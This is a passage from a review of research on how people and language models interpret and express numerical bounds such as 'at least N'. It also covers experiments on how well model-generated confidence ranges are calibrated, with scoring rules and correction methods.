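Degen and Goodman, who found a similar effect of task with "some", suggested the simpler explanation that listeners' conclusions are noisier because they combine uncertainty about the speaker with uncertainty about the situation. Noise can hide a real difference between two phrases. Cremers and colleagues reply that their inference results look different in kind, not just noisier. But they designed their model to fit these four experiments, and they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for the assumption that the edges of a speaker's knowledge are especially prominent to her, so the effect of task is better established than the reason for it.

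They also propose the shortcut only for demanding experiments, and suspect that listeners in ordinary conversation usually consider the alternatives. This is supported by one of their examples, in which a parent is asked whether she has the three children needed for a tax rebate and her reply, "Yes, I have at least three children," sounds strange.

### The effort of reading a bound

If inferring ignorance takes effort, readers should slow down where they do it. Westera and Brasoveanu had participants reveal the witness's answer one word at a time by pressing the space bar. After a "how many" question, participants read "under" about 10% more slowly in "at most ten of the diamonds under the bed" than in the version with "less than" (confidence interval 1% to 20%). The slowdown did not appear with the other three questions. Participants in that second experiment may have stopped paying attention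 to the issue, because every item, including the fillers, ended with the judge inferring ignorance.

*Pragmatic effects of more than and at least in incremental interpretation* (Alexandropoulou, Dotlačil and Nouwen, 2017) reports an eye-tracking experiment that analysed data from 37 Dutch readers. In one text, the narrator describes a busy day at Wesley's tattoo parlour. The narrator either knows exactly how busy it got or has only an impression, then says that Wesley tattooed "at least ten people" or "more than ten people" that day.

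With "at least", the odds that readers returned to "ten people" were about one and a half times as high when the narrator was unsure as when the narrator knew. With "more than", no such difference appeared at the number, but readers who went back to the words after the number spent longer there when the narrator was unsure.

Alexandropoulou and colleagues conclude that readers of "at least" look back at the number to work out that the narrator considers both exactly ten and more than ten possible. For "more than", they suggest that readers either make a weaker inference about ignorance or wonder afterwards why the narrator didn't choose "at least". Re-reading alone can't confirm that readers have any of these thoughts. The statistical evidence is also weak, with an effect just under the usual threshold among dozens of tests, although the same researchers found the same effect in 2016.

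In a pretest, 18 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well a sentence with "at least" or "more than" followed from a narrator's claim to know the number. "At least" averaged 5.6 and "more than" 5.4, a difference well within chance. These ratings suggest that "at least" does not always imply ignorance. They seem to contradict the card game, where participants objected to "at least" from a speaker who knew. But nobody in the story asks how many people Wesley tattooed. The story mentions that he aims for eight a day, so readers may have taken "at least ten" to mean that he beat his target.

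### Rules with "required" and "allowed"

"At least" can state a minimum when it is used in a rule, so it should suit a knowledgeable speaker better there. McNabb and Penka tested this with 40 participants. In one story, an applicant asks a company's secretary how many works to put in a portfolio. Depending on the version, the secretary was involved in the selection process, apologizes for not knowing the requirements, or doesn't indicate whether they know them. Participants rated the coherence of the secretary's reply, again from −5 to +5.

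| Wording of the rule | Speaker knows | Not stated | Speaker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Required to have at least 3" | 3.59 | 2.89 | 1.14 |
| "Allowed to have at least 3" | 2.42 | 2.21 | 0.32 |
| "Required to have at most 3" | 2.60 | 3.04 | 0.93 |
| "Allowed to have at most 3" | 3.44 | 3.17 | 1.32 |

When the secretary knew the rules, participants rated "required" highest with "at least" and "allowed" highest with "at most". McNabb and Penka conclude that these combinations can state a limit without suggesting that the speaker is ignorant, while "allowed to have at least 3" still suggests it somewhat. In the last column, where the secretary doesn't know the rules, "allowed to have at least 3" has the lowest rating, although their conclusion predicts that it should fit best there. They think participants expected a secretary to know the rules, and so gave lower ratings to any rule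 stated by one who didn't.

In another experiment, 40 people read what a professor had said about the length of a term paper and judged whether a student's paper complied. When the professor said the paper "has to be at least 15 pages long", they accepted 17 pages in 90% of cases and 13 pages in about 5%. When the professor said it "can be at least 15 pages long", the figures were 84% and 16%. Most participants took even the "can" sentence, which is odder, to set a minimum, perhaps by reading "can" as "must". They could answer only yes or no, so the experiment shows which rule they understood but not whether they thought the professor was sure of it.

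### "At least N" in reply to "how many?"

Someone who asks how many errors a document contains and hears "at least 12" can reasonably conclude that the speaker probably doesn't know the total. The conclusion is only probable because listeners in these experiments drew it with moderate confidence and had been told that the witness was cooperative. The experiments don't show how far it holds for a speaker with something to hide.

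The appropriate strength depends on how people actually use the phrase:

odds of ignorance after hearing "at least" = odds beforehand × (how often speakers who don't know say it / how often speakers who know say it)

If a speaker were equally likely to know or not know the exact number, and speakers who don't know were, for illustration, five times as likely to say "at least" as those who do, hearing "at least" would raise the probability that the speaker doesn't know from 50% to 83%. The card game suggests that the true ratio is well above one after a "how many" question, but appropriateness ratings don't measure how often speakers use a phrase, and none of these experiments counted what speakers choose to say.

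The listener can also conclude that the speaker thinks the total could be exactly 12, as the quantity-based account predicts. Cremers and colleagues cite an experiment by Mendia in which someone asks who completed a quiz and gets the reply, "I don't remember, at least Ann and Bill. But not only them." Participants found this considerably more acceptable than the matching reply to a "how many" question, which was "at least two. But not only two."

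## Experiments on how models interpret modified numbers

Language models have to interpret bounds as well as express them. For example, an assistant answering questions about a report that mentions "at least 12 errors" has to interpret that phrase. Researchers have tested how models interpret such phrases far less often than they have tested how people do, and the study that comes closest to testing "at least N" used pictures of boxes.

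### Eight boxes and four apples

In *The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference*, Cho and Maeng (2025) adapted the card game in which people rated Mary's answers about her hand. Each picture showed eight boxes. In one version, all eight were open and four held apples. In the other, two were closed and four of the open ones held apples, so there could be more than four apples.

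The experiment used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept pictures as well as text. With each picture, the model received one of three sentences: "There are four apples in the boxes", or the same sentence with "at least four" or "more than three" in place of "four". The model was told to answer "True" or "False" to whether the sentence was appropriate for the picture. There were 70 sets of pictures and sentences, each run ten times, for a total of 4,200 answers per model.

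Cho and Maeng analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of "True", or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Their coefficients are:

| Term | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value ("four", all boxes open) | 2.76 | −3.84 |
| Two boxes closed | −1.72 | −0.04 |
| "At least four" | +0.98 | +11.28 |
| "More than three" | −1.33 | +6.85 |
| Extra for "at least four" with two boxes closed | +1.81 | +2.62 |
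| Extra for "more than three" with two boxes closed | +1.99 | +1.34 |

All of these are statistically significant except Gemini's −0.04. To get a prediction, one adds the terms that apply. For GPT-4o, "at least four" with two boxes closed comes to 2.76 − 1.72 + 0.98 + 1.81 = 3.83, or a 98% chance of "True". The same sums for a typical item give these chances:

| Sentence | GPT-4o, all open | GPT-4o, two closed | Gemini, all open | Gemini, two closed |
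|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four" | 94% | 74% | 2% | 2% |
| "At least four" | 98% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| "More than three" | 81% | 85% | 95% | 99% |

Cho and Maeng conclude that the wording influenced the models more than the visible evidence did. The table supports this conclusion for the two modified numerals. Closing two boxes hardly changed GPT-4o's answers to either phrase, while replacing "at least four" with "more than three" lowered its acceptance rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

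Their description of the boxes' effect is less reliable. They write in one place that closing the boxes made GPT-4o less likely to accept "at least four" and in another that it made GPT-4o more likely to, but the coefficients add up to almost no change. They also treat Gemini's −0.04 as the overall effect of closing the boxes, but in a regression with those extra terms, it applies only to plain "four".

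### What a true-or-false answer can show

"At least four" and "more than three" are literally true of both pictures, so a model that checked only literal truth would answer "True" every time, whatever it understood about a speaker's knowledge. Closing two boxes affects the truth of only the plain "four" sentence, which is correct when all the boxes are open and unsupported when two are closed. GPT-4o accepted that sentence 94% of the time with all the boxes open and 74% with two closed, so it did take the closed boxes into account when they affected a sentence's truth.

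Cho and Maeng interpret a higher rate of "True" for "at least four" as a stronger association with ignorance of the exact number. But a reader who thinks "at least four" suggests ignorance should object to it when every box is open, as people did in the card game when Sue had asked how many face cards Mary held. GPT-4o accepted the phrase about 98% of the time when every box was open. The prompt also gave the model little reason to object, since nobody in the task asks how many apples there are or is described as giving the answer.

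Gemini's results have a more basic problem, because it almost always rejected "There are four apples in the boxes" when all the boxes were open and there were four apples. It may have miscounted. A model that counted five apples would reject "four" and accept both other sentences, which is the pattern in the table. The researchers had shrunk the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have made the apples harder to count.

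Cho and Maeng justify the format by citing work by Coppock and Brochhagen in which truth judgments were better at detecting ignorance implicatures in people than questions about whether one sentence implies another. They acknowledge that they had no human comparison group and that a rating scale might have shown more. Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. A repeat with current models could use the question from the witness experiments by asking whether the person describing the boxes knows the exact number of apples.

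### A laptop for $51

Newer experiments have used only text, with unmodified numbers. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) converted 258 published psychology experiments into a common format so that people and models could take the same tests. In one item, Fred has bought a laptop, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and Fred replies, "It cost $51." Participants rate the probability of each of ten prices from $50 to $10,001, and the researchers rescale each person's ratings to add up to 100%.

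The 66 people in the original data gave about 19% to $51 and spread most of the rest over $50, $500, $501, $1,000 and $1,001. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% to $51 in all ten runs, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90% to 95% in five runs and rated every price the same in the other five.

The rescaling may make people look more sceptical than they were. Someone who rates $51 at 80 and five other prices at 60 each ends up with 21% on $51, even though they think it is the most likely price. Wu and colleagues chose this item as an illustration because models and people disagreed so sharply on it. Across the whole experiment, Gemini's average ratings accounted for 39% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 79% for a new group of 30 people.

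These figures measure how closely a model's interpretations match people's, not whether they are correct. Gemini interpreted the $51 price literally, and Fred may have found a used laptop for that amount, but the people in the experiment evidently considered what laptops cost.

### Knowing prices without using them

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, following a 2014 study by Kao and colleagues of how people interpret stated prices for an electric kettle, a watch and a laptop. Each model estimated the probability of every candidate price, ten times per question. The correlations with people's answers were 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.53 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. The models' tendency to interpret the numbers literally limited these correlations.

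Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested round numbers. People usually understand "It cost $50" as "around $50" and "It cost $48" as exactly $48. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the probability of other prices within three dollars from the probability of the stated price. People were slightly more inclined to take the non-round numbers as exact. All three models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, treating the round numbers as the exact ones.

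To find the cause, Tsvilodub and colleagues used a formula from the Rational Speech Act framework, which expresses Grice's reasoning in probabilities. The listener considers what the item might have cost, how the speaker might feel about the price, and whether the speaker wants to convey the price, the feeling or both:

P(price, feeling given the words) ∝ P(price) × P(feeling given the price) × Σ [P(words given the price, feeling and goal) × P(goal)]

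The sum is over the speaker's possible goals. Suppose Daniel says his kettle cost $10,000. Kettles almost never cost that much, so P(price) is tiny for the literal reading. It is much more likely that he paid more than he wanted to and is exaggerating to show it.

The researchers then prompted the models for each part of the formula separately. The models' estimates of how likely each price was correlated with people's at about 0.9, and their estimates of whether a buyer would find a price expensive correlated at 0.78 to 0.97. When the researchers put a model's own estimates into the formula, the results correlated with people's interpretations at above 0.9. The models' direct answers agreed much less with the formula, at 0.64 at best. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about what things cost but do not apply it when interpreting what someone says.

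The diagnosis is more persuasive about the models' knowledge than about their reasoning. Kao and colleagues designed the formula to fit human answers, and Tsvilodub and colleagues adjusted two of its settings to human data for each model. The formula's success therefore shows that the models' price estimates are good enough to produce human-like interpretations when the formula supplies the reasoning.

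A prompt with a worked example also raised the correlation, to 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.56 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini. The example explained why someone who says her toaster cost $1,000 is probably exaggerating. A version that mentioned only typical toaster prices raised it more, to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.77. But that example also gave a 75% chance that the "$1,000" toaster had really cost $50, so it showed the models the kind of answer the researchers were looking for. The models may have copied the pattern without reasoning much about speakers.

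### "$500" and "about $500"

A bound or an approximation also affects how a reader judges the person who gives it. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 371 people from an earlier experiment. In one of six stories, Jamie says that a bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500". The listener is either an insurance agent handling a claim for the stolen bicycle or a friend who is casually considering buying one. Participants rated Jamie from 1 to 7 on traits such as "competent", "knowledgeable" and "pedantic".

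People rated speakers who gave the precise form as more competent, knowledgeable, well-prepared and helpful, but also more pedantic. For most traits, precision helped more when the situation called for it, as with the insurance agent. Every model reproduced the direction of all ten significant effects.

The models were less accurate about the size of the effects. Mühlenbernd divided each model effect by the corresponding human effect and averaged how far the ratios were from 1:

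deviation = average of |model effect / human effect − 1|

If precision raises people's ratings by half a point and a model's by a full point, the ratio is 2 and the deviation is 1. In other prompts, Mühlenbernd asked the model to consider why the speaker might have chosen those words, or gave it a worked example about alternative wordings.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
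|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as people | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Consider the speaker's knowledge and motives | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Example about alternative wordings | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Both additions | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Claude and Gemini exaggerated how much better a precise speaker sounds. Asking them to consider the speaker's knowledge and motives reduced the exaggeration, while the example about wording increased it. The prompt about knowledge and motives told the model to list possible reasons and then give only a number, so it is unclear how much reasoning it produced.

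The ratings also don't measure an ignorance inference in the strict sense, because a speaker can sound less knowledgeable without the listener concluding that they don't know the price. Jamie could remember the exact figure and say "about $500" to be brief. But the models judged the same words differently depending on who had asked, which is some evidence that they are sensitive to context. In the box experiment, nobody had asked anything, and the evidence was in a picture.

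### Context or familiar associations

A model could produce this result by association alone. Insurance claims and exact figures often occur together in text, so the model might have learned that "about" sounds worse in a claim without working out what Jamie knows. Tests of other implicatures show how hard it is to tell whether a model is relying on association or reasoning about what the speaker knows.

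*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses 271 remarks that imply something, each with a follow-up that cancels or weakens the implication. For example, a speaker on the telephone says, "Some places nail them for tax", which implies that not all places do, and then adds, "I think they all do that now." Models had to say whether the implied statement was true, both before and after they were given the follow-up.

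On the 46 items with "some", Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got all 46 right when the researchers removed the conversation and asked only about the implied statement. "Not all places do this" is a safe guess about almost anything, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model drew any conclusion from the word "some".

General knowledge helped less with the 50 items from real telephone conversations that depended on more than a single word. For instance, one speaker says that they live close to a golf course, which implies that they play golf there. People recognized 78% of these implications and Llama 3.3 70B recognized 60%. The other models in the main comparison did worse than guessing.

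Models also had trouble revising their answers after a follow-up. On the same conversations, people both recognized the implication and lowered their confidence after the follow-up in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the best model, Qwen 3 32B in reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 kept its earlier answer 96% of the time when the follow-up was irrelevant. When the follow-up cancelled or strengthened the implication, it updated correctly only 32% of the time in each case.

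The GPT-5.4 figures may understate the model's ability. For OpenAI's models, the researchers estimated confidence by asking each question ten times and counting the answers. If a model answers "True" all ten times, its measured confidence can't rise, so a follow-up that should raise confidence would count as a failure even if the model interpreted it correctly.

None of the items used "at least", but a model would need the same skill when someone gives a bound and then offers the exact figure.

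The way researchers question a model also affects the result. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot". People readily infer "not all" from "some" but are less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". A model that interprets these words as people do should therefore draw some of these inferences more often than others.

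Cho measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "The soup is not hot" and "The soup is hot" after "The soup is warm", and separately by asking it which conclusion followed. The two measures were only weakly related, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 and some near zero or negative. When prompted with both conclusions side by side, Qwen2 models in some cases chose the implicature almost every time. Cho scores this as high accuracy, but people often don't draw the weaker implicatures. Only certain combinations of model and question produced differences between word pairs like those seen in people.

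The probability measure also has a weakness, because an extra word such as "not" tends to make a sentence less probable whatever it means. This could explain some of the low scores. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, with at most 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2 family. Cho's results are better evidence about the methods than about what current assistants understand.

Together, the experiments suggest that models respond to context when it fits a familiar pattern, such as precision in an insurance claim, and do much worse when they have to work out what a particular speaker means. They don't show whether "at least" is familiar enough for models to infer that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, because the one experiment that used the phrase didn't test inferences about a speaker's knowledge.

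### From reading a bound to writing one

A model could interpret "at least 12" perfectly and still answer "12" after finding 12 items in 40 of 60 pages. To write a suitable bound, it has to keep track of what it has and hasn't checked. Even then, a tendency to give short, exact replies can lead it to leave out the bound.

Cho's two measures show that a model's explicit judgments may not match the probabilities from which it generates text. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closer to testing how models choose words by asking them how likely a speaker was to use certain words, given the true price, the speaker's feelings and the speaker's goal. When they added these estimates to the formula, its correlation with people's interpretations was 0.76 to 0.80, lower than when it used only the price and feeling estimates. The models' estimates of what speakers say seem less human-like than their estimates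 of what things cost. However, the models were still judging an imagined speaker rather than choosing their own words.

Interpretation experiments can show whether a model distinguishes a bound from an exact number, which it needs to do to choose between them sensibly. GPT-4o made this distinction in the box experiment. With two boxes closed, it accepted "at least four" 98% of the time and plain "four" 74% of the time, which is the right preference for a speaker who can't see into every box. But Cho and Maeng supplied both sentences and didn't ask GPT-4o how many apples there were, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have used "at least" unprompted.

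## Tests of the numerical ranges that models give

Researchers who ask models for a quantity usually tell them to give a lower and an upper limit and to be, say, 90% sure that the true value lies between them. Unlike a model judging somebody else's sentence about apples, the model has to choose the limits itself, though it doesn't choose whether to give a range.

### Scoring a range

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a model's 90% ranges contain the true value much less than 90% of the time, the model is overconfident and its ranges are too narrow. Coverage alone is not enough, because a model can score well with ranges too wide to be useful, such as "between zero and a trillion".

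Researchers therefore also consider width. The interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972, combines width and misses for a range from l to u:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the range, or 0 if the range contains it)

Here α is the share of misses that the confidence level allows. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses the true value adds 2/α = 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true value is 170. The range 100 to 150 is 50 wide and misses by 20, so it scores 50 + 20 × 20 = 450. The range 80 to 200 contains 170, so its score is just its width, 120. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how to apply such scores to COVID-19 forecasts.

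A forecaster gets the best average score by being honest. Raising the lower limit by one unit narrows the range, which lowers the score by one point, but it adds 20 points whenever the true value lies below the limit. These effects balance when the true value has a 1 in 20 chance of lying below the limit. The best lower limit is therefore the 5% quantile and, by the same reasoning, the best upper limit is the 95% quantile.

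### Scoring "at least"

"At least 12" has no upper limit. Treated as a range, it is infinitely wide, so its interval score is infinite even when it is true. Statisticians score a single limit with the pinball loss instead. For a lower bound L that should hold with 90% confidence, the target is the 10% quantile, and the loss for a true value y is:

0.1 × (y − L) if y is L or higher

0.9 × (L − y) if y is below L

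If the true value is 20, "at least 12" is eight too low and has a loss of 0.8, while "at least 25" is five too high and has a loss of 4.5. The loss per unit is nine times as large when the bound is too high as when it is too low, so the 10% quantile has the lowest expected loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) attributes this general result to Koenker and Bassett (1978).

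The interval score is 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for each limit. A 90% range is thus a pair of one-sided claims, "at least l" and "at most u", that should each hold 95% of the time.

An ordinary "at least" has no stated confidence level, but the best lower bound depends on one. Suppose the assistant has read 40 of 60 pages and found 12 errors. If errors occur independently and at the same rate on the unread pages, its best lower bound at 90% confidence is 15, with an expected loss of 0.38, compared with 0.60 for 12. The best bound falls to 13 at 99% confidence and reaches 12 only at about 99.75%. Someone who scored the assistant at 90% confidence would therefore mark it down for saying "at least 12", even though 12 is the only one of these bounds that needs no guess about the unread pages.

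### Forecasts of numbers in the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions written from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had to forecast, for example, the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025 (117.6 million ounces) and the number of deaths confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India flight 171 (260). In the main test, models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% range.

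No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The best model therefore missed about twice as often as it should have, and the worst nearly four times as often.

Coverage also fell as the numbers grew. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models covered it more than 80% of the time. Above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. (For the interval score, Qin and Andriushchenko took logarithms of the limits and the true value, so that missing by 10% costs the same for dozens as for millions.)

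Every model tended to give wider ranges when the middle of the range was further from the true value, which suggests that the models can partly tell which questions are hard. But width and error were both measured relative to the true value, and that alone can produce part of the pattern. If the true value is much smaller than a model's estimate, dividing by it makes both the width and the error look large.

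In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests of reasoning effort, more reasoning improved coverage for most models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points. GPT-5.1 peaked at 78% at medium effort and fell to 76% at high effort.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They found no consistent benefit from extra reasoning, which made the models' ranges wider without significantly improving how often they contained the true value. Ranges that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort.

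Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its ranges contained the true value for about 43% of the population statistics at a requested 95%, and for 65% to 73% of the news forecasts at a requested 90%. Coverage evidently depends as much on the questions as on the model. The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results. In their example prompt, Hobor and colleagues ask for a "95% confidence interval" around a percentage, and in statistics that phrase often refers to the sampling error of a survey. A model that interpreted it this way would give a narrow range around its guess, however unsure it was of the guess.

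Even a poor range can contain some information. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), six models gave probability distributions for real-world quantities, and these were about as informative as five observations from the underlying data.

Newer models still give ranges that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (2026) tests models on estimating causal effects from data and giving a 95% range for each estimate. GPT-6 Astra's ranges covered the true effect 46% of the time. Across 12 models, 72% of the ranges that missed were centred within 25% of the true effect but were too narrow to include it. Coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the most badly measured data, so the models widened their ranges too little as data quality fell.

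### Asking for more confidence

A 99% range should be wider than a 90% range for the same question. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation problems from school science competitions. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Three small commercial models gave 99% ranges that contained the correct power of ten only 65% of the time on average, and asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the answer.

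Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, found the same thing on numerical questions about finance, medicine and general knowledge. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini, which makes it possible to compare its coverage:

| Confidence requested | Estimation problems (Epstein and colleagues) | Finance (Bahaj and colleagues) | Medicine (Bahaj and colleagues) | General knowledge (Bahaj and colleagues) |
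|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | – | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | – | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 63% | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 59% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| 99% | 64% | – | – | – |

At a requested 60%, the medical ranges look perfectly calibrated, but only because the model covered about 60% whatever it was asked for.

Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the length of a range and the confidence requested. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage because the correct answers run from single digits into the trillions, and a few enormous ranges can hide any tendency for the others to widen as the requested confidence rises. In the printed prompt, the formula for the chance that the answer lies below the lower limit gives 55% at the 90% level instead of 5%. If the prompt given to the models contained the same error, their instructions were contradictory.

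Relative to the size of the numbers, the ranges were widest for finance, where the models did worst, and narrowest for general knowledge. The models apparently adjusted the width of their ranges to the difficulty of the question but not to the percentage in the prompt. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three later models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, all three gave wider ranges for higher percentages, but the ranges were too narrow at every level, most noticeably at 95%.

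### A narrow view of the possible answers

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's information supports a broad spread of answers, but that on each occasion the model considers only a slice of it and treats the slice as the whole. They call this a perception tunnel. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, a range that should have coverage 1 − α will have:

coverage = β × (1 − α)

With β at 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59% for a 90% range, 62% for a 95% range and 64% for a 99% range. This resembles the plateau in the table, but a model that gave the same range regardless of the percentage requested would also produce a similar plateau.

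Another result from the same experiment supports the idea that the model's written ranges understate its uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the powers of ten that GPT-4o-mini rated most probable as the first token of its answer. These ranges covered 85%, 89% and 90% of the true answers at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. They had better interval scores than the written ranges at 95% and 99%, but a worse one at 90%, where the penalty for their extra width outweighed the benefit of better coverage.

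If the tunnel theory is right, the slice changes from one attempt to the next, so asking repeatedly should reveal more of the spread. Bahaj and colleagues tried something similar by combining three of GPT-4o-mini's ranges, using the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. Coverage rose from 68% to 76% on general knowledge and from 18% to 34% on finance. Combining ranges this way can't reduce coverage, but it wouldn't have increased it if the model had given the same range each time.

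### Widening the ranges afterwards

A developer who knows that a model's ranges are too narrow can widen them by a measured amount. The method is called conformal prediction, and Epstein and colleagues apply it in four steps:

1. Have the model give ranges for a set of questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate max(L − y, y − U), which is how far the true value y lies outside the range from L to U. The result is negative if y is well inside.
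3. Sort these distances and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of questions. With 500 questions and a 99% target, this is the 496th smallest.
4. For every new question, move both limits outwards by that distance.

The corrected ranges reach the target coverage on average if the new questions resemble the old ones. In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target and improved the models' average interval score by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. But it moves the limits by the same amount for every question, including those where the model's narrow range was justified.

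Hobor and colleagues instead make the correction proportional to the width the model gave. They say the ranges need to be two to five times as wide, but their formula extends the new range by two to five full widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide.

The same steps work for a lower bound, using only L − y. To correct an assistant's claim of "at least N errors", a developer would need documents with known error counts in which the assistant had left a similar share of the pages unread.

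### Reading the spread from inside a model

Sampling many answers is a slow way to measure how widely a model's answers vary. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tried to predict the spread from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while processing the input. They gave Llama-2-7B, an older and fairly small model, sequences of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then trained a small separate network (a probe) with the pinball loss to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the hidden states alone.

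On artificial sequences, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real data from collections the probe hadn't seen in training, they contained 82%, or 68% when the probe was trained only on artificial sequences.

Coverage here is measured against the model's own answers rather than the true values, so Piskorz and colleagues recover something closer to intrinsic confidence. One of their seven quantiles, the 5% quantile, is a lower bound on what the model is likely to write, and the probe can estimate it before the model writes a digit. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information when it words an answer.

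### Checking answers against each other

A tester can find some errors without knowing the correct answers. The forum post *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* asked six models for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the number of species in various groups of birds. Each group had its own session, so the models couldn't consult their earlier answers. A genus can't contain more species than the family it belongs to, so its quantile at each level should be no higher than the family's. Some of the weaker models gave estimates that broke this rule.

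The author thinks the test is too small to distinguish between the best models and isn't sure that any of them understood the quantiles. Such a check also doesn't show which of two conflicting answers is wrong.

The test would detect even fewer inconsistencies in ordinary wording. "At least 40 species" for a genus and "at least 30" for its family can both be true because neither sets an upper limit, but 40 and 30 would be inconsistent as 10% quantiles.

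### From requested ranges to an unrequested "at least"

The lower limit of a 90% range is an "at least" claim, so these tests come close to measuring how reliable a model's lower bounds are. But coverage combines misses at both ends of the range, so GPT-5.4's 75% coverage on the news forecasts could mean that its lower limits were almost never too high or that they were too high a quarter of the time.

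The upper and lower limits of a range probably can differ a good deal in how often they are right. On a set of American health statistics, the median estimate from the models that Hobor and colleagues tested was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Because the guesses were so low, presumably most of the misses were at the upper end, and models would have been right much more often if they had given only lower limits. Where models tend to guess too high, the lower limits would be wrong more often.

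Ordinary bounds also come without a stated confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without specifying 90% confidence, coverage dropped from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. We can't say the models missed a target, since the prompt didn't set one. But a reader who took such a range as nearly certain would be wrong about a third of the time.

Models sometimes add a range that nobody requested. When asked to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave 4.76 million and a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. This is a single example, and a range is a natural part of a forecast, so it is weak evidence of how assistants respond when someone asks for a count.

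A partial count also differs from a forecast because it can provide a lower bound. The overconfidence these studies found is a good reason to distrust "12 to 18" from the assistant with 20 unread pages, but it is little reason to distrust "at least 12", because the assistant has already found 12 errors.

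## Experiments on whether a model's wording matches its confidence

A model that gives a range when told to may still write just "12" when nobody asks for a range. In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a test for answers in ordinary words, in which a response counts as faithful if it sounds as confident as the model is.

### Scoring the words

The test compares two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the model's intrinsic confidence in a claim, estimated from 20 repeated answers. The other is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim with only the response to go on. A second model, Gemini Ultra, rates it. In the instructions that Yona and colleagues gave it, "I think" before the number of a television episode earns a decisiveness of 0.8. The score is then:

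faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The score is an average over all the claims in a response. It falls when the model hedges a claim that it never changes or states an uncertain one without hedging.

To estimate confidence, the researchers count only contradictions between a model's answers. An earlier method by Kuhn and colleagues treats two answers as the same only if each implies the other. Under that stricter rule, "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" count as different answers, although they don't contradict each other. The same happens with bounds. "15" implies "at least 12" but not the other way round, so a model that gave both would seem less confident under the stricter rule. The researchers' instructions for judging contradictions include an example with a bounded count, in which "over 80 movies" contradicts "75" as an answer to how many movies Brad Pitt has been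 in.

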